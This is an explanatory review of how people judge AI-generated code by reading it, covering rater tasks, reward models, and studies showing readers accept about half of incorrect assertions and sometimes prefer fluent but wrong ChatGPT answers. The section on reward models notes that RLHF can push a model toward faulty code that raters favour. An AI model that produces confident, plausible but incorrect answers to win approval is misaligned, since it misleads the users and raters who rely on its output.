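# Judging generated code by reading it rather than running it

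## How people are asked to judge generated code

A language model can write a program from a request in ordinary English, but the program may not work even if it looks right. People therefore spend a lot of time judging code they did not write. Programmers do it when they decide whether to keep a coding assistant's output. Raters, who may be contractors, students or volunteers, are asked to assess a model's output so that its developers can compare it with other models or train it further.

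Raters can judge generated code by reading it, or by running it on chosen inputs and observing what it does. Reading is quicker and needs no set-up, and raters often rely on it even when they could run the code.

### The rating task

Raters usually see a request and two answers to it, and pick the better answer. The chipmaker NVIDIA has published a large collection of such choices, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), along with the instructions given to the raters. Its code portion contains 8,857 pairs of answers in 14 programming languages. The requests came from real ChatGPT users, and two different models answered each one. Scale AI, a company that supplies raters, recruited people with work experience in software engineering. Each rater scored both answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, overall helpfulness and two matters of style. The rater then chose one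 of six options ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or a seventh, "Neither response is valid", and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Three to five raters judged each pair independently.

The instructions asked raters of code to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. Raters could use a search engine but no AI tools. The instructions didn't mention running the code, so a rater may have tested it or only glanced at it before giving a score. Wang and colleagues counted keywords in the written justifications for code and found that 55% had a word related to correctness, 54% had one related to clarity or structure, and 38% had one related to length or detail. This is a crude measure, and a rater can write "accurate" without having checked.

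The amount of code people have to compare varies widely. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected users' choices between two candidates in three settings: short completions inside a code editor, edits to a highlighted passage, and chat answers. The candidates typically differed by 5 lines for completions, 9 for edits and 123 for chat answers. Other people then judged 30 examples from each setting. Their majority verdict matched the original user's choice for 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. These figures are rough because each is based on only 30 examples, and a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, since the original user knew what the code was for.

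A choice between two answers also mixes taste with correctness, and ordinary rating tasks record both in a single score. Some researchers deliberately remove correctness from the comparison. For *CodeAlignBench* (2025), developers with 3 to 16 years' experience chose between two solutions that had both passed every test. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 raters used a six-point scale to compare snippets that differed in one known way, such as the number of comments.

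Sometimes the rater sees one piece of code and says whether it works. The wording of the question can greatly affect how accurate the answers are. In a check on 100 pieces of generated code in *SCCGBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that call web services, two annotators judged whether the code "can run successfully". They were too optimistic, and matched the result of execution only 55% of the time, with a kappa of 0.05 (kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). Yet they agreed closely with each other, which shows that raters can be consistent and still be wrong. When the annotators instead judged three specific parts of each call (the host, the address on that host and the type of request), their agreement with the corresponding automatic check reached a kappa of 0.90.

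### From ratings to a training signal

Many of these ratings are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), a study from OpenAI, notes that RLHF takes advantage of the fact that judging an answer is usually faster and easier than writing a perfect one. People cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose.

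In a common design, the reward model gives each answer a score. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that raters prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a three-point lead about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices. The language model then writes several answers to each prompt (four in the work of Wang and colleagues), the reward model scores them, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

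No step in this process runs the code. A reward model of this sort learns from text and people's judgments of it, so if raters favour a certain kind of faulty program, training pushes the language model to write more of it. Cleaning the data does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings of each pair, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement on code was then high, with a kappa of 0.90, weighted to penalise large disagreements more. But raters also agree when they all overlook the same fault, so high agreement does not show that their ratings are correct.

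Raters are not always specialists in the code they judge. A company that hires Python programmers cannot know in advance which of the many thousands of Python libraries users will ask about. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues studied reported a median of five years' experience with Python, but some still lacked the knowledge that particular tasks needed. OpenAI warned in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that as its models become more accurate, their mistakes become subtler, which makes comparing responses harder for raters.

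*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a company that, instead of giving raters a set task, collects judgments from its senior engineers' everyday conversations with a coding assistant. A separate model reads the conversations and extracts the judgments. "No, revert it" counts as a rejection, while accepting the result and moving on to the next requirement counts as approval. The engineers know their own code and have a stake in it, which gives their judgments an advantage over a stranger's rating. But if nobody notices a fault by the next message, the method presumably counts the code as a success.

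### What counts as correct

Code can be correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, which states what the code should do. A programming contest supplies exact rules, but in a rating task the specification is usually the user's request, perhaps one sentence long, and the rater has to fill in what the user assumed but didn't state.

A unit test runs code on one input and checks whether the result matches what the specification requires. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, a test might supply 3, 9 and 4 and expect 9. The same function may crash on an empty list. If the specification allows it, an empty list is an edge case, meaning a valid but unusual input, and code often fails on these.

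Running code can mean a quick trial or systematic testing. In a quick trial, a rater tries one or two easy inputs, often the example in the request, and sees whether the output looks right. This catches little beyond crashes and gross mistakes. Systematic testing means going through the specification, choosing inputs that cover both ordinary and edge cases, and working out the right answer to each beforehand. Even then, the tests can be wrong. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) cites audits of popular coding benchmarks that found tests rejecting valid solutions and accepting incomplete ones.

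A rater can make two kinds of error. False acceptance, which some papers call a false positive, means judging incorrect code to be correct. A false alarm is a report of a fault that is not there. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 20 of them incorrect, and a rater accepts 5 of the 20 and raises false alarms about 8 of the 80 correct ones. The false acceptance rate is 25%, and the false alarm rate is 10%. Of the 77 programs the rater accepts, only about 6% are incorrect. If a better model writes 100 programs with 4 incorrect ones, and the same rater accepts one of the 4, the incorrect share of the accepted programs falls to about 1%. That fall is due entirely to the better model. The rater still misses a quarter of the incorrect programs, and would miss more if the remaining faults were subtler.

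When a rater correctly picks the better of two broken programs, the choice doesn't show that both are broken. Raters could select "Neither response is valid" in such cases, but Wang and colleagues told them to reserve it for egregious problems, and removed from the data every pair for which at least one rater had selected it.

### A fault that reading and a quick run both miss

In a study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors planted faults in ChatGPT's code for others to find. The paper illustrates this with a very small function, written in response to a request for Python code to make a list of n lists. The correct version and the one with the planted fault are shown below.

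```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]    # correct

def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n                  # faulty
```

In Python `[]` is an empty list, and `[[]]` is a list with one empty list inside it. The correct version creates a fresh empty list n times. The faulty version creates one empty list and then repeats it, so that all n entries are the same list under different positions. Most of what a rater might try gives no hint of this:

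| What the rater tries | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Print the result for n = 3 | `[[], [], []]` | `[[], [], []]` |
| Print the result for n = 0 | `[]` | `[]` |
| n = 1, add 5 to the only list | `[[5]]` | `[[5]]` |
| n = 3, replace the first list with `[5]` | `[[5], [], []]` | `[[5], [], []]` |
| n = 3, add 5 to the first list | `[[5], [], []]` | `[[5], [5], [5]]` |

The two functions differ only in their last line. The faulty one handles the obvious edge cases, 0 and 1, correctly. Replacing the first list is also harmless, because it puts a new list in the first position and leaves the shared one unchanged. But adding an item to one list makes it appear in all of them, and this may happen hundreds of lines away from the function that caused it.

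The faulty version is arguably more attractive to a reader because it is shorter and resembles `[0] * n`, a standard and safe way to make a list of n zeros. Wang and colleagues told their raters to lean towards the shorter answer when two seemed tied. A rater who saw no difference between these functions and followed that rule would choose the wrong one. The request also omits the requirement that the lists be separate, though anyone who has used such a list knows that they must be.

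An inserted bug is a fault that a person deliberately added to working code, while a natural error is one the model made itself. The distinction matters for any experiment on raters because the faults people insert may differ from those models produce.

### Why raters read code that they could run

The code often will not run as it stands. It may need a library that the rater has not installed, a database that only the user has, or a file that the user mentioned but never attached. The completions that Mittal and colleagues collected are a few lines meant for the middle of an existing file, and they do nothing without the rest of it.

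Writing tests also adds work. The rater must know the right answer for the chosen input, which can mean solving part of the problem by hand. To think of a test that exposes the fault in the shared list above, the rater would already have to suspect it. Requests such as "make this faster" do not define a right answer to test for.

Raters may also lack paid time to run code. *Humans in the machine*, a bianet news report on the platforms that supply raters to AI companies, describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. This is one person's account, and she worked in communications, but the same platforms hire programmers. Under similar terms, a rater who spent twenty minutes installing libraries would not be paid for that time.

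Better tools remove some of these obstacles. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, argue that judging long code by eye is exhausting and often takes expertise, because people have to simulate its execution in their heads. On their public website, two anonymous models answer a user's request, and the site installs the necessary packages, runs both programs in isolation and shows the results side by side. Users can try the programs and edit the code before voting for A, B, a tie or "both bad". In one example, two photo gallery programs look equally plausible as text, but running them makes it obvious which is better. The team collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months and ranked the models using 4,731 votes, excluding conversations in which no code had run. Running code this way works best for faults that are visible in the results, whereas the faulty `n_lists` would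 still print three empty lists that look correct.

Heiner and colleagues have a model, rather than a person, run the code. Senior engineers wrote 1,287 criteria in advance for the benchmark's 60 tasks, and the grading model inspects and runs each attempt before giving a verdict on every criterion. It uses test results as evidence, but they do not determine the verdict. To check the grading models, two engineers judged the same attempts on five tasks. They agreed with each other on 85% of 293 verdicts and on the better of two attempts in 14 of 15 cases. Their judgments were not wholly independent, however, because wherever three candidate grading models had been unanimous, both engineers saw the models' verdict before giving their own.

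## How readers decide whether code is correct

To judge code by reading it, a person has to work out what the code would do and compare that with what it should do. Readers usually form an idea of what to expect before they look at any code. Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, had ten experienced reviewers think aloud while reviewing 25 real changes from their own work queues. In 21 of the reviews, they used the change's title and description to get an idea of what the code would contain. One reviewer saw that a change added a counter for a certain kind of data loading, guessed that it would count the loads per request and log them, and then found code that did so. The reviewers read small changes from top to bottom. In larger ones, they started with the easy parts or the core of the change, or split it into chunks. They were free to run the code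 but tested it in only four reviews.

Readers get through code faster when they already have an expectation of it, because they only have to confirm that the code matches. One reviewer remarked, "This is pretty much what I expected to see. So I'll just approve it". Readers who do this risk approving faulty code, which can also look much as expected.

For generated code, the prompt often serves as the description. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed short Python files. People had written all of the code, but some passages were labelled with the name of a fictional AI tool and the prompt it had supposedly received. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt. Five of them treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that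 they matched. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code did, and two did both. Using the prompt as documentation seems riskier, because a reader who thinks they already know what the code does has less reason to work it out. This is a guess, since the researchers supplied no tests and did not score whether participants found the faults.

### Five ways of checking

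Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, looked at what happens once the reader turns to the code. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. The assertions in this study stated what a function's result must satisfy, and language models had written them. Ten programmers thought aloud while judging five assertions each, and the researchers identified five strategies:

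- Clause comparison: the reader splits the description into separate requirements and looks for the piece of code that matches each one.
- Logic walk-through: the reader follows the data through the code step by step, keeping track of the values.
- Positive example: the reader picks an input and confirms that the code handles it properly.
- Negative example: the reader finds an input on which the code goes wrong.
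- Intuition: the code seems right or wrong, and the reader cannot say exactly why.

Most people combined several of these methods. In 31 of the 50 responses, they read the English text first and then checked it against the code. In 7 they began with the code, and in 10 they went back and forth. The other two responses gave too little detail to classify. Clause comparison was common on the easier assertions. It is quick, but readers can end up checking only whether the expected elements are present. A scientist interviewed for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) described looking for a loop of the expected kind and asking, "Do the function calls look familiar?"

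Participants used a negative example for 18 of the 29 assertions they judged incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 cases they wanted to confirm a fault they already suspected. They only occasionally looked for a counterexample to an assertion that seemed fine.

Of the 12 responses that involved intuition, 7 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. This does not show that intuition caused the errors, because people probably fall back on it when their other methods have failed to settle an assertion.

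### An assertion that survives clause comparison

One of the functions in the study, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold, and False otherwise. Kaufman and colleagues give an assertion that a model wrote for it, which amounts to this (`ret` is the function's result):

```python
close = any(abs(i - j) < threshold
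            for i in numbers
            for j in numbers
            if i != j)
assert close or not ret
```

This means that if the function returned True, the list must contain two numbers, i and j, that differ by less than the threshold. A reader who compares the description with the code clause by clause finds a match for every part. "Any" matches `any`, "closer than the threshold" matches `abs(i - j) < threshold`, and "two numbers" matches the two loops and `i != j`, which keeps a number from being compared with itself.

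But `i != j` does something else. Programmers often use i and j for positions in a list, and if they were positions here, the condition would be right. In this code they are the numbers themselves. The condition therefore skips every pair of equal numbers, including two separate entries that happen to have the same value. Equal numbers are as close as numbers can be, so the function should return True for them. Trying examples reveals this only if the reader picks the right one:

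| List | Threshold | Correct result | Assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1.0, 1.3, 5.0]` | 0.5 | True | passes |
| `[1.0, 3.0, 5.0]` | 0.5 | False | passes |
| `[]` | 0.5 | False | passes |
| `[2.0, 2.0, 2.3]` | 0.5 | True | passes |
| `[2.0, 2.0, 5.0]` | 0.5 | True | raises an error |

Even a list with a repeated number may not expose the bug. In the fourth row, 2.0 and 2.3 are also close, so the code finds that pair and the assertion passes. The bug shows only when the repeated numbers are the only close pair. A correct version would loop over positions and compare the numbers there.

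The assertion's second weakness is that it checks nothing when the function returns False, so a broken function that always returned False would pass every time. Kaufman and colleagues treat this as incompleteness rather than incorrectness. They count an assertion as incorrect only if it raises an error on a correct result.

In the main experiment, 76.9% of participants who saw a correct assertion for this function recognised it as correct, but only 17.6% of those who saw an incorrect one recognised it as incorrect.

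The gap was wider still for `common`, a function that returns the distinct values shared by two lists, in sorted order. 92.3% recognised the correct assertion as correct, and 10.0% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect. The incorrect assertion limits how many times each value occurs in the result, which seems to rule out duplicates, but it doesn't exclude duplicates that were already in the first list. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the right result is `[1]`, but the assertion requires `[1, 1]`. Both this fault and the previous one appear only when a list contains a repeated value, so a reader who doesn't think of repeated values will find nothing wrong with either incorrect assertion.

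The odds of judging an assertion correctly were about twice as high when it checked a value's type or required an arithmetic equality. They were lower for if-then conditions, such as the one above, and for conditions on the elements of a list, though the evidence for both decreases is weak.

### Recognising correct and incorrect code

The main experiment was an online survey of 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each item showed a short function with its description, an assertion about its result, and in most cases a comment explaining the assertion. Participants assumed the function was correct, and said whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately and how confident they were. The survey presented the code as text, and the paper does not say whether participants were allowed to run it elsewhere.

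They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct and 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. In this setting, they therefore accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions (the false acceptance rate) and rejected 26% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). Their odds of judging an assertion rightly were nearly three times higher when it was correct.

Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Half of the items were correct, and participants accepted about 62% of all items. Someone who accepted 62% at random would be right about 62% of the correct items and 38% of the incorrect ones. The participants beat both figures by about 11 percentage points. The gap between 74% and 49% comes from their readiness to accept items.

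Participants' confidence averaged between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Rechecking only the low-confidence judgments would therefore help little. The researchers also found no sign that programming experience, Python skill, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy.

Participants spent an average of 123.0 seconds when they rightly rejected an incorrect assertion and 97.1 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. On correct assertions, right and wrong answers took about equally long (103.4 and 108.4 seconds). The longer times for rejecting incorrect assertions may partly result from noticing a fault, because the think-aloud sessions showed that people who suspect one also spend time constructing an example to confirm it. People who stop early may also miss faults, but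 these figures don't show that reading more slowly would have helped them catch more.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest two causes of the asymmetry. People may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or they may find it mentally harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right. The second seems plausible given how the task works. A reader can prove an assertion incorrect with one counterexample, but has to think of it first. No finite number of successful examples proves that an assertion holds for every input, so in practice readers accept an assertion when they run out of objections, and those who run out quickly accept more of them.

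The experiment can't separate the two causes, because no group judged the same assertions while believing that a person had written them. Some indirect evidence counts against the first cause, an uncritical attitude to AI. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 28 participants, most of them students, checked and repaired faulty code from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They could run the code, and often did. The half who knew that Copilot had written it fixed 57.7% of the bugs, while the other half fixed 44.6%. Khojah and colleagues found that practitioners looked longer at the same passage when it was labelled as AI-generated, by as much as 60% for the most complex code, although the length of their eye movements suggested that they scanned it no more closely.

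Trust may still affect what people look for. Twelve of Khojah and colleagues' 32 participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors from it and paid more attention to style and readability, which makes a fault like `i != j` easier to miss.

Two further results suggest that readers' readiness to accept assertions varies. For one function in the survey, `match_parens`, the tendency was reversed: 82.4% recognised the incorrect assertion as incorrect, and only 18.2% recognised the correct one as correct. (Figures for single functions are rough, since each assertion received about 14 judgments on average.) In the think-aloud sessions, 30 of the 50 assertions were incorrect. Participants called 29 incorrect and gave 11 wrong answers in all. If every response ended in a verdict, they accepted 6 of the 30 incorrect assertions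 (20%) and rejected 5 of the 20 correct ones, whereas survey participants accepted about half of the incorrect assertions for the same five functions.

Perhaps having to explain their reasoning to a researcher made people check more carefully. Ten people are too few to confirm this, and they differed from the survey participants in other ways, such as seeing an accurate comment with every assertion. Still, the result suggests that reading can achieve more than 49%.

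### Do explanations help?

Language models usually explain the code they write, and people use the explanations to check it. Several scientists in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* did this. One asked the model what an unfamiliar function did, found that the answer made sense, and was convinced.

Kaufman and colleagues originally set out to study the effect of such explanations. They prepared five versions of each item, one of them without a comment. In the other four, the comment matched the assertion exactly, was stricter, was looser, or was stricter in some ways and looser in others. For example, a looser comment for `common` states that the result is sorted and that its elements occur in both lists, but omits that they must be unique.

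The researchers predicted in a publicly preregistered plan that comments would improve accuracy. They found no significant improvement, even from exact comments. People took longer with an exact comment than with none (114.5 seconds versus 94.3), so they seem to have read the comment without benefiting much from it.

An exact comment on a wrong assertion describes the wrong rule in fluent English. For the faulty `has_close_elements` assertion, it might read "when the result is True, two different numbers in the list are closer than the threshold". Most readers would accept "two different numbers". The comment saves them from deciphering the code, but the hard part is noticing that the rule differs from the one they wanted.

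Participants were less accurate when a comment required less than the assertion did. They were right on 54.3% of these items, and the odds of a right answer were 0.58 times those with exact comments. They were also more confident than people who saw no comment, at 4.25 against 3.99. Accuracy without a comment was 62.7%, but the paper presents the comparison with that figure as anecdotal. Its abstract refers broadly to "low-quality explanations", but the reported loss of accuracy concerns only comments that left something out.

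In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in eight AI-written analyses of sales data. The participants had only the explanations and could not see or run the code. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the best performers earned a bonus. Participants caught no flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. They caught errors more often than omissions. For example, most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the seasons, although marketing people know about seasons. Comparing clauses has the same limitation if the reader works only from the text, because nothing in it indicates what the author left out.

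Setting out the steps of an explanation separately helped readers notice one simple flaw. An AI that was supposed to find the best price in a range had tried only one price. Five of ten participants noticed this when the explanation was in ordinary paragraphs, and eight of nine in a second group noticed it when the steps were separate. Only four of nine noticed it when the researchers also listed alternative methods for each step, though the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. With groups this small, the safest conclusion is that the form of an explanation matters, in ways that are hard to predict.

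Explanations can change how people feel about code without making them better judges of it. Li, Treude and Turel (2026) found in *Do comments and expertise still matter?* that comments made programmers more likely to adopt AI-generated JavaScript functions, whatever their expertise. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fuller explanations raised software engineers' trust in an AI reviewer, but those who received the fullest explanations followed its recommendations less often than those who received moderate ones. That study did not test whether explanations help people spot a wrong recommendation.

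### What an acceptance is worth

As the earlier example of a rater judging 100 programs showed, accepted code can be mostly correct simply because the model rarely fails. The survey figures make it possible to work out how much a reader's approval adds. Suppose a share p of the items is correct, and readers perform as they did in Kaufman and colleagues' survey, accepting 73.9% of the correct items and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted items that are correct is then

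0.739p / (0.739p + 0.510(1 − p)).

The same reasoning gives the share of rejected items that really are incorrect.

| Correct before reading | Correct among accepted | Incorrect among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 65% |
| 90% | 93% | 17% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 2% |

Approval multiplies the odds that an item is correct by only about 1.45 (0.739 divided by 0.510), regardless of how good the model is.

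Rejections become less informative as models improve. If 900 of 1,000 items were correct, readers would reject 49 of the 100 incorrect items but also about 235 correct ones, so roughly five out of six rejections would be false alarms. A developer who has seen many false alarms may start to ignore rejections.

These calculations assume that people would accept and reject at the same rates however rare the faults were. Half of the assertions in the survey were incorrect. Readers who see one fault in every hundred items might well become less watchful, and so raise fewer false alarms but miss more faults.

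### How far the result reaches

The assertions came from *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them for a standard set of short Python problems. Those models are old and their error rates are now of little interest, but the experiment measured what people noticed, and human readers have not changed much since 2023. A bigger concern is how Kaufman and colleagues chose their items. They kept 26 functions for which a model had written both a correct and an incorrect assertion, and excluded syntax errors and logically trivial assertions. This left few easy cases, so readers might catch a larger share of the faults in an unfiltered sample.

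The difference between correct and incorrect assertions surprised the researchers, who analysed it after noticing it in the data. Their registered plan covered only the effect of comments. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but a repeat with the hypothesis fixed in advance would be more convincing. The findings about types of assertion deserve less weight because they come from a series of exploratory tests, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

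Judging an assertion also differs from judging a whole program. An assertion packs a lot of logic into a line or two, without the intermediate steps and named variables that make ordinary code easier to follow. A program has many more places where a reader could miss a fault. Kaufman and colleagues expect readers to do worse on longer code, but their data can't show this.

Readers did better in an experiment with whole Java methods. For *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) inserted four or five bugs into each method, such as a plus changed to a minus or a number off by one. The 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, searched for the bugs by reading alone. They found 66.9% of the bugs in code they had never seen, 80% in code they had produced earlier with a chatbot's help, and 88.5% in code they had written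 themselves. In the unseen code, 17 of the 134 places they marked were false alarms.

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59.3% of the bugs they found in their own methods, and for 34.3% in the methods made with the chatbot. Someone who remembers the original code has a very exact expectation to compare the code with. A rater seeing a stranger's request and a model's answer for the first time is closest to the 66.9% case.

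Even that figure probably overstates how well a rater would do. Oertel and colleagues told people to look for bugs, and every method contained several, so participants never had to decide whether to accept the code as it stood. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' study did have to make that decision. They judged one assertion at a time, and each had an even chance of being correct.

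## Why fluent but incorrect programming answers are sometimes preferred

Language models usually present code inside a written answer, with a diagnosis of the problem, an explanation and some advice. When people compare two such answers, the prose can sway them as well as the code. *Who Answers It Better?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023; published at the CHI conference in 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with those on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Participants preferred the human answers in nearly two-thirds of comparisons, but some preferred ChatGPT's answers, including incorrect ones. Later work sometimes overstates this result. For example, *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) cites the paper for the claim that many developers prefer ChatGPT.

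### What ChatGPT's answers were like

The researchers sampled 517 questions, split about equally among conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. Roughly half were posted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They gave each question's title, text and tags to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5 at the time, and kept the first answer.

Two people labelled the answers sentence by sentence, comparing each answer with the accepted one on Stack Overflow and consulting documentation, tutorials and blog posts. An answer could differ from the accepted one and still count as correct. The two labellers agreed poorly at first, with a kappa of 0.45, so they revised their definitions until they reached 0.83 on a fresh batch. They then divided the remaining answers between them, so most answers had only one judge.

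In the study, 52% of the answers contained errors. Some were wrong almost throughout, while others had only a few wrong lines. Of the incorrect answers, 54% had a conceptual error, usually because they missed the point of the question. False statements of fact appeared in 36% and faulty code in 28%, and an answer could have more than one kind of error. Much of the study is therefore about incorrect advice rather than broken programs.

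The 52% error rate is now out of date. Even at the time, it varied with the age of the question: 47% of answers were incorrect for questions older than ChatGPT, and 58% for newer ones. In the same study, GPT-4 correctly answered six of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

Kabir and colleagues compared the language of ChatGPT and human answers to another 2,000 questions, using a program that counts words in psychological categories. ChatGPT's answers scored 21% higher for analytical wording and 13% higher for "clout", a measure of confident, influential language. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 10% rarer and fillers were 83% rarer, but words of certainty such as "always" were no more common. ChatGPT's confident tone seems to have come more from leaving out phrases like "I guess" than from claiming certainty.

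A separate classifier rated 85% of ChatGPT's answers and 73% of the human answers as positive in sentiment. ChatGPT's answers were also longer, averaging 266 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 214, and the labellers judged 77% of them not concise.

### An incorrect answer that reads well

One of the paper's examples concerns a C++ program that stores values in ten places, numbered 0 to 9. It should stop when the user enters a position outside that range, but it crashed instead. These are its two conditions, slightly shortened:

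```cpp
if (i >= 0 || i < 10) { myData[i] = v; }               // store the value
if (i < 0 || i >= 10) { cout << "Exit."; return 0; }   // stop
```

In C++, `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". Every number is either at least 0 or below 10, so the first condition is always true. If the user enters 12, the program writes to memory outside the array before it reaches the line that should stop it. The accepted answer pointed this out and changed the first `||` to `&&`.

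ChatGPT's answer instead identified the second condition as the error and changed its `||` to `&&`. No number is both below 0 and at least 10, so the revised program could never stop.

| Position entered | Original program | ChatGPT's correction | Accepted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | stores the value and continues | stores the value and continues | stores the value and continues |
| 12 | writes outside the array and may crash | writes outside the array and may crash; never stops | stops |

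ChatGPT's answer seems convincing on a quick reading because it identifies one line as the cause of the error, gives a reason and supplies replacement code. The programmer did confuse "and" with "or", but in the other condition. The answer ends with the remark that the new condition can never be met, as though this were the aim. A reader who tried the correction with 5 would see it work.

### Which answers programmers preferred

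The 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' user study were 11 university students and one software engineer, all recruited by word of mouth. Eight called themselves proficient programmers, three competent and one a beginner. The researchers picked eight of the 517 questions, and ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly. Participants saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted Stack Overflow answer in the same visual format and in random order, without being told which was which. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities, said which they preferred, guessed which came from a machine, and marked one answer or neither as incorrect.

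Each participant had 20 minutes and could skip questions on unfamiliar topics. They could search the web and read documentation, but not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. Together they rated 56 pairs of answers, so each pair took a little over four minutes on average, including the ratings.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Stack Overflow | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.41 | 3.21 |
| Usefulness | 4.21 | 3.42 |
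| Conciseness | 4.16 | 3.69 |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The human answers scored significantly higher on everything except comprehensiveness, where the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were incorrect. They failed to identify the incorrect answer 39% of the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for someone choosing at random between "answer 1", "answer 2" and "neither".

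### What the 77% means

The 77% is a share of only the 35% of choices that went to ChatGPT, so participants preferred an incorrect ChatGPT answer in about 27% of all comparisons (0.77 × 0.35).

The figure also depends on how many incorrect answers participants saw. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers (62.5%) were incorrect. If participants had rated all eight questions and chosen without regard to correctness, about the same share of the ChatGPT answers they preferred would have been incorrect. But each participant rated only about five questions, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the later questions probably received fewer ratings. The share of incorrect answers among the 56 rated pairs could therefore have been well above or below 62.5%.

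This greatly affects the interpretation. The table shows what the 35% and the 77%, taken as given, would imply for different shares of incorrect answers.

| Rated pairs in which ChatGPT was incorrect | ChatGPT preferred when incorrect | ChatGPT preferred when correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 16% |
| 62.5% | 43% | 21% |
| 77% | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 30% | 79% |

If 62.5% of the ChatGPT answers shown to participants were wrong, participants chose ChatGPT twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right. If 77% were wrong, correctness made no difference, and if more than 77% were wrong, they chose ChatGPT more often when it was right. We can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that 77% of the ChatGPT answers they chose were wrong.

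The exact percentages are puzzling too. The paper gives the preference for ChatGPT as 34.82%, which would be 19.5 of the 56 pairs, so the researchers may have split one pair evenly between the two sides. The 39.34% for missed errors cannot be a simple share of the pairs, because no fraction with a denominator below 61 rounds to it. The 77.27% fits 17 of 22, but only 19 or 20 choices went to ChatGPT. Averaging each participant's own percentage could produce such numbers, but this is a guess. It is safest to treat all three as approximate, especially as the 56 pairs came from only 12 people.

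In an earlier version of the paper, the abstract gave the rate at which participants preferred ChatGPT as 39.34%, but the results section gave it as 34.82%. The abstract probably used the wrong number, since 39.34% was also the rate of missed errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), a study of what influences people's ratings, repeats the 39% figure.

### The reasons participants gave

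In interviews afterwards, 10 of the 12 participants said that correctness had influenced their preferences, and 8 mentioned qualities such as conciseness and comprehensiveness. Of the six who mentioned the style of the language, four preferred ChatGPT's polite, well-structured prose and two preferred the casual tone of Stack Overflow. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

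Participants described checking answers largely by reading. Ten said they had read the answer for flaws in its logic, seven had looked up unfamiliar terms, and four had compared the two answers to see which made more sense. The researchers observed that participants caught obvious errors but often missed or underestimated those that took a programming environment or documentation to confirm. Two participants marked an answer as correct and preferred it even though it contained an obvious error.

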